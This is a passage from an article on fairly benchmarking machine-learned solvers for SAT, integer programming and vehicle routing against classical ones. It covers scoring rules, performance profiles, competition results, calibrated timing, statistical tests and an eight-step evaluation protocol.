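The network is twice as fast as the heuristic on average. If the user starts ten independent copies of each solver and stops at the first success, the heuristic is almost three times as fast as the network, because running ten copies divides λ by ten but leaves μ unchanged. Ribeiro and Rosseti devised a numerical method for computing the probability that one solver reaches the target before another, and Martinez (2016) implemented it in *tttplot*. With one copy of each solver in this example, the network finishes first 62 per cent of the time.

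For a whole test set, the penalised average runtime (PAR) combines solving times and failures. PAR-*k* counts an unsolved instance as *k* times the time limit:

$$\mathrm{PAR}_k = \frac{1}{N}\left(\sum_{\text{solved}} t_i + k\,T\,N_{\text{unsolved}}\right)$$

The SAT Competition uses PAR-2 for its 2026 ranking, so a formula still unsolved at the 5,000-second limit counts as 10,000 seconds. The choice of *k* can change the result considerably. WalkSNC had a twelvefold lead over the standard WalkSAT program when each failed run counted as ten times the limit. With PAR-2, the same runs give about 420 seconds for WalkSNC and 1,840 for WalkSAT, a ratio of 4.4.

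A performance profile needs no penalty. Dolan and Moré, in *Benchmarking Optimization Software with Performance Profiles*, divide each solver's time on an instance by the best time of any solver on it. If the fastest solver takes 2 seconds and another takes 6, the second has a ratio of 3. The profile gives the share of the *N* instances on which solver *s* has a ratio of at most τ:

$$\rho_s(\tau) = \frac{1}{N}\,\bigl|\{p : r_{p,s} \le \tau\}\bigr|, \qquad r_{p,s} = \frac{t_{p,s}}{\min_{s'} t_{p,s'}}$$

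At τ = 1, the profile gives the share of instances on which the solver was the fastest. At large values of τ, it approaches the share that the solver can solve at all. In one of Dolan and Moré's tests, LOQO was the fastest on about 61 per cent of the problems. Within a factor of 4 of the best time, LOQO and MINOS each solved about 70 per cent. SNOPT was fastest less often but eventually solved over 90 per cent. An average time would have hidden these differences and let the few hardest problems dominate. A single problem can change a profile by at most 1/*N*, where *N* is the number of problems. *Best practices for comparing optimization algorithms* (2017) recommends the method because it combines speed with success rate, and *Benchmarking Optimization Algorithms with Quality Profiles and Test Set Profiles* (2026) still lists it among the most widely used tools.

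But a profile depends on which solvers are included. Suppose A takes 1, 1 and 3 seconds on three instances, and B takes 3, 3 and 1. A is within a factor of 2 of the best time on two instances and B on one. If we add a solver C that takes 0.1 seconds on the first two and 10 on the third, A is within a factor of 2 on none of them and B still on one. B now looks better than A, although neither has changed. Near τ = 1, a profile also counts narrow wins, and two programs that follow nearly the same SAT heuristic can differ twofold in speed because of their code. When different programmers wrote the learned solver and the classical one, the profile is more informative at τ = 2 and above.

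### What shared harnesses have shown

A harness is a program that runs every solver on the same instances and machine, stops it at the limit and checks its answers. *The Machine Learning for Combinatorial Optimization Competition (ML4CO)* (Gasse, Bowly and colleagues, 2022) describes a 2021 competition that used one. Entrants had to improve SCIP on three families of similar integer programs. They could train on up to 10,000 instances per family, and the organisers then ran the submitted code on hidden instances. The three tasks were finding good solutions in 5 minutes, making branching decisions for 15 minutes, and choosing SCIP's settings for a 15-minute run. The scores were integrals over the run, so a slow network lost points without a separate penalty.

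This affected how the entrants designed their solvers. The winners of the branching task found that averaging the outputs of several networks did not work, because each decision took longer and SCIP made fewer of them. They averaged the networks' weights into one network instead. They also found that closer imitation of strong branching did not guarantee a better score. On one family, a network that agreed with strong branching 81.0 per cent of the time scored 4,841 on the test instances, while an earlier version that agreed 80.3 per cent of the time scored 5,289.

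The table gives the branching scores, where higher is better.

| Family | Random choice | Organisers' baseline | Winning entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item placement | 3,301 | 4,938 | 7,562 |
| Workload apportionment | 624,929 | 624,044 | 623,996 |
| Shipping (anonymous to entrants) | 31.1 million | 31.0 million | 32.8 million |

Random branching beat the baseline model on two of the three families and the winning network on one. Without the random-branching results, the baseline would have looked like a reasonable standard. In the task of finding good solutions, the winning team used classical heuristics such as greedy placement, rounding and small integer programs.

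In the settings task, tuning SCIP reduced the integral of the gap by a factor of 1.08 to 2.33 compared with the default settings, depending on the family. A learned solver that beats a default SCIP baseline by a factor of two may therefore have gained no more than tuning would. Networks benefit from tuning too. *ML4CO* (2021), by the team that won the settings task, argues from the branching task that a simple GNN can be a very strong baseline if researchers tune it, train it properly and choose the right data.

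*The EURO Meets NeurIPS 2022 Vehicle Routing Competition* (Kool, Bliek et al., 2023) describes a contest in which every entrant started with a strong baseline, a version of HGS that had won an earlier competition. Each submission ran in an identical software container with one CPU core and one GPU. The ten best teams went on to a final with 100 hidden instances and longer time limits.

In the static half of the competition, the solver knew all orders in advance. The ten finalists' average costs differed by at most 0.09 per cent, and the organisers concluded that many instances were too small for anyone to improve on HGS. In the dynamic half, orders arrived during the day, and the solver had to decide each hour which to dispatch and which to hold. The top nine teams' costs were spread over 6 per cent. The winners trained a model to predict the value of dispatching each order immediately, and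 a modified HGS used these predictions to choose the orders and build the routes. Their dynamic cost on the public leaderboard, preserved on ORTEC's *EURO Meets NeurIPS 2022 Vehicle Routing Competition* page, was 15 per cent below that of a greedy policy that dispatches every order at once. Neither of the organisers' two learned baselines beat the greedy policy.

The top two dynamic entries relied on machine learning. The third simulated possible future orders instead and came within 0.3 per cent of the second, so the organisers' conclusion that all the best dynamic entries relied on machine learning is too broad. A team that trained a network by reinforcement learning finished ninth. The competition is still good evidence that a learned component can help a strong classical solver with a decision the solver was not built to make.

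The scoring rule, which averaged each team's ranks on the static and dynamic problems, also affected the result. OptiML beat Team SB by 0.02 per cent on the static problem and lost to it by 0.3 per cent on the dynamic one, yet finished ahead overall because it ranked two places higher on the first and only one place lower on the second. Ranks ignore the size of a difference, so a benchmark should also publish the objective values, as this one did.

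Recent harnesses have closed other loopholes. The SAT Competition asks every team in the 2026 main track for 20 new formulas. At least ten must be too hard for MiniSat to solve in a minute but solvable by the team's own solver within an hour. The rules on the competition's *Competition Tracks* page limit memory to 32 gigabytes and require a certificate for every answer. According to *The Results of SAT Competition 2025* (Codel, Fazekas and colleagues, 2025), a formula counts as unsolved if the proof checker runs out of time, and a solver that returns a wrong assignment is disqualified.

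FrontierCO, a 2025 benchmark by Feng and colleagues, supplies training data, checked reference solutions and a common evaluation program, because self-generated instances can vary even with the version of Python. An illegal solution counts as a gap of 100 per cent and a full hour of running time. The gap is the main score, and time is reported only for reference, since it depends on hardware and programming language. This keeps slow code from affecting the score directly, but with a one-hour limit the main score does not distinguish a solver that needed a second from one that needed 50 minutes. Separate runs in fast mode provide some of this missing information.

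### Calibrated time

A benchmark harness normally needs identical, otherwise idle machines. In *Solving Mixed Integer Programs Using Neural Networks*, Nair, Bartunov and colleagues (2020) did more than 160,000 runs, which took nearly a million CPU and GPU hours on a shared cluster of mixed machines. Other people's jobs slowed theirs down, so ordinary timing was unreliable.

Their remedy was to solve a small integer program called vpm2 repeatedly on another thread of the same machine while the main solver ran. On an idle reference machine, vpm2 takes 1.989 seconds. They convert elapsed time as follows:

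$$\Delta t_{\text{calibrated}} = \Delta t_{\text{elapsed}} \times \frac{1.989\ \text{s}}{\text{current time for vpm2}}$$

If vpm2 currently takes 4 seconds, the machine is running at about half speed, so 100 elapsed seconds count as about 50. A published processor rating such as PassMark's can't provide this adjustment, because it doesn't reflect what else the machine is doing.

To test the method, they solved each of four instances 1,000 times. The table gives the standard deviation of the measured times as a share of their mean.

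| Instance | Elapsed time, cluster | Calibrated time, cluster | Elapsed time, idle machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| air05 | 98% | 3.2% | 0.6% |
| swath1 | 62% | 8.7% | 1.0% |
| n5-3 | 32% | 3.8% | 0.7% |
| dano3_3 | 22% | 14.4% | 0.6% |

Calibration makes a shared cluster usable for measuring large differences, but on dano3_3 the noise is still 24 times that of an idle machine. The method also measures only CPU speed, so vpm2 would not show whether another job was competing for the graphics processor.

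Nair and colleagues also took unusual care over the baseline. For each family of instances, they tried all 64 combinations of SCIP's main settings on 200 practice instances with up to three hours per run, or up to 38,400 hours of computing per family. They ran every test with five random seeds and reported results by node count as well as by time. Their best learned solver beat the tuned SCIP by PAR-10 on four of six test sets, by very different margins. On one set it needed less than a hundredth of the time. On another, a packing problem at Google, it scored 70,026 against 77,338 with a 10,000-second limit, so at least two-thirds of the runs must have timed out for both solvers.

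### Baselines, repeated runs and statistical tests

In their guidelines for machine-learning researchers who test vehicle routing solvers, Accorsi and colleagues recommend using the best available specialised programs as baselines. They name HGS-CVRP, FILO and SISR for heuristics and VRPSolver for exact solutions. VRPSolver consistently handles up to 200 customers, whereas a simple formulation in a general solver such as Gurobi often fails beyond about 20. Baselines should also run efficient code, and they insist that researchers should not penalise a competing method for its efficient implementation.

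Solvers that make random choices need several runs per instance, typically 10 or 50, and the paper should compare averages, not best runs. Training a learned solver also involves chance, so two training runs of the same design produce different networks. Kurin and colleagues found a spread among their five training runs.

Accorsi and colleagues recommend the Wilcoxon signed-rank test to check whether a difference could be luck. For each instance, the researcher subtracts one solver's average cost from the other's, then ranks the differences from smallest to largest, ignoring their signs. If the solvers were equally good, the ranks of the positive differences would add up to about as much as those of the negative ones. The p-value is the probability that equally good solvers would produce a split at least as uneven as the observed one. Comparing the solvers on the same instance keeps large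 differences between instances from hiding smaller ones between solvers.

A researcher who makes many comparisons will eventually find a difference by chance. The Bonferroni correction accounts for this by dividing the p-value threshold by the number of tests. Accorsi and colleagues give an example with a threshold of 0.025 and two tests, so a p-value has to be below 0.0125 to count as significant. In that example, HGS-CVRP beat SISR with a p-value of about 0.000004.

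But the average gaps of those two solvers differ by only 0.08 percentage points. The test shows that this difference is unlikely to be due to chance on instances like these, but not that it matters to a user or that it comes from a better algorithm rather than faster code.

They also suggest two charts. A convergence chart is an anytime curve, which plots the gap against running time. A performance chart has one point per solver, with average time on one axis and average gap on the other, and shows which solvers are both slower and worse than some rival. The performance chart is the best option when a rival's source code is unavailable and the researcher has only one published time and gap for it.

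### A protocol in eight steps

The following protocol combines these methods with the controls from the experiments on step limits, code speed and hardware.

1. State the question. "Does the network choose better moves?" calls for equal steps, and "Which program should a dispatcher run?" calls for equal time on the dispatcher's hardware. Settling this first prevents a researcher from running one experiment and drawing the other conclusion, as when a win over WalkSAT at 10,000 steps becomes a claim about solving SAT.

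2. Choose the strongest available baselines and tune them on the same practice instances that the network learns from. Include a simple greedy method. This catches weak baselines, such as Gurobi on the travelling salesman problem, and it would have caught the network that lost to a greedy algorithm on independent set.

3. Run every solver in one harness, on the same instances and with the same scoring rule, and let the harness recompute every cost. This catches times copied from papers with different thread counts, and scores that differ because one group kept the best of ten runs and another the median.

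4. Report steps, seconds and steps per second for every solver, and define a step. This separates the quality of the moves from the speed of the code.

5. Sweep the budget over several orders of magnitude, for example 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 seconds, and print the whole curve. This catches rankings that hold only near one cut-off. A single long run with a log covers all shorter limits for a solver like WalkSAT. Simulated annealing needs a separate run for each limit, because its cooling schedule depends on when it has to stop.

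6. Include the classical solvers in fast mode, stopped when they reach the network's quality. This catches speed-ups that exist only because the classical solver spent its time on accuracy the network never reached, as HGS did in Afifi's 10-second runs.

7. Replace the network with something trivial, such as random numbers, a constant or a simple formula, and leave the rest of the program alone. Tune the search settings separately for each version. This catches results that come from the surrounding search, as with the heat maps for the travelling salesman problem.

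8. State what the clock covers. The list should include start-up, loading the network, passing files between programs, the batch size, the number of threads and the hardware. Training belongs in a separate line, with the number of instances at which it pays off. This prevents disputes like the one over UTSP.

Steps 4 and 5 together need only a small table. For the invented learned solver L and classical solver C from the start, it would look like this:

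| Time limit | L (500 steps per second) | C (1,000,000 steps per second) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s | fails after 50 steps | fails after 100,000 steps |
| 1 s | fails after 500 steps | succeeds after 1,000,000 steps |
| 10 s | fails after 5,000 steps | succeeds after 1,000,000 steps |
| 100 s | succeeds after 10,000 steps | succeeds after 1,000,000 steps |

The same rows answer both of the questions in step 1.

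### What a small team can drop

The protocol needs a moderate amount of computing by the standards of machine learning. Running five solvers on 100 instances with ten seeds and a limit of 1,000 seconds takes at most 5 million seconds, or about 1,400 core-hours. A 32-core machine would finish in under two days, although 32 simultaneous runs slow one another down by competing for memory.

Separate runs at 1, 10 and 100 seconds add only 11 per cent to the compute time of the 1,000-second runs, so a team that can run the longest limit has little reason to skip the others. A team without enough compute for the 1,000-second runs should drop them, which cuts the total time by 90 per cent, and restrict its claims to limits of up to 100 seconds.

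A team short of compute can also cut repeated runs with different seeds if it can generate as many instances as it likes, since 1,000 instances with one run each give a more reliable average than 100 instances with ten runs each. Repeated runs are worthwhile on a fixed public collection, where no further instances exist. Repeated training takes more compute. A team that trains only one network can still fairly test that network, but not the training method.

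A paper can also use fewer baselines, as long as it keeps the strongest one. One well-tuned specialised heuristic is a more useful baseline than five learned solvers from earlier papers. Running the network on a single CPU thread is optional if the paper reports the share of time spent on the GPU and the speed-up the GPU provides.

Replacing the network requires one more set of runs and no training, and it can overturn a paper's main claim. Counting steps and describing what the measured time includes take only care. Getting strong baselines to run takes the most work, but small teams benefit from earlier harnesses. After the 2022 routing competition, the OptiML team released its solver as PyVRP, an open-source package that machine-learning researchers can call from Python.
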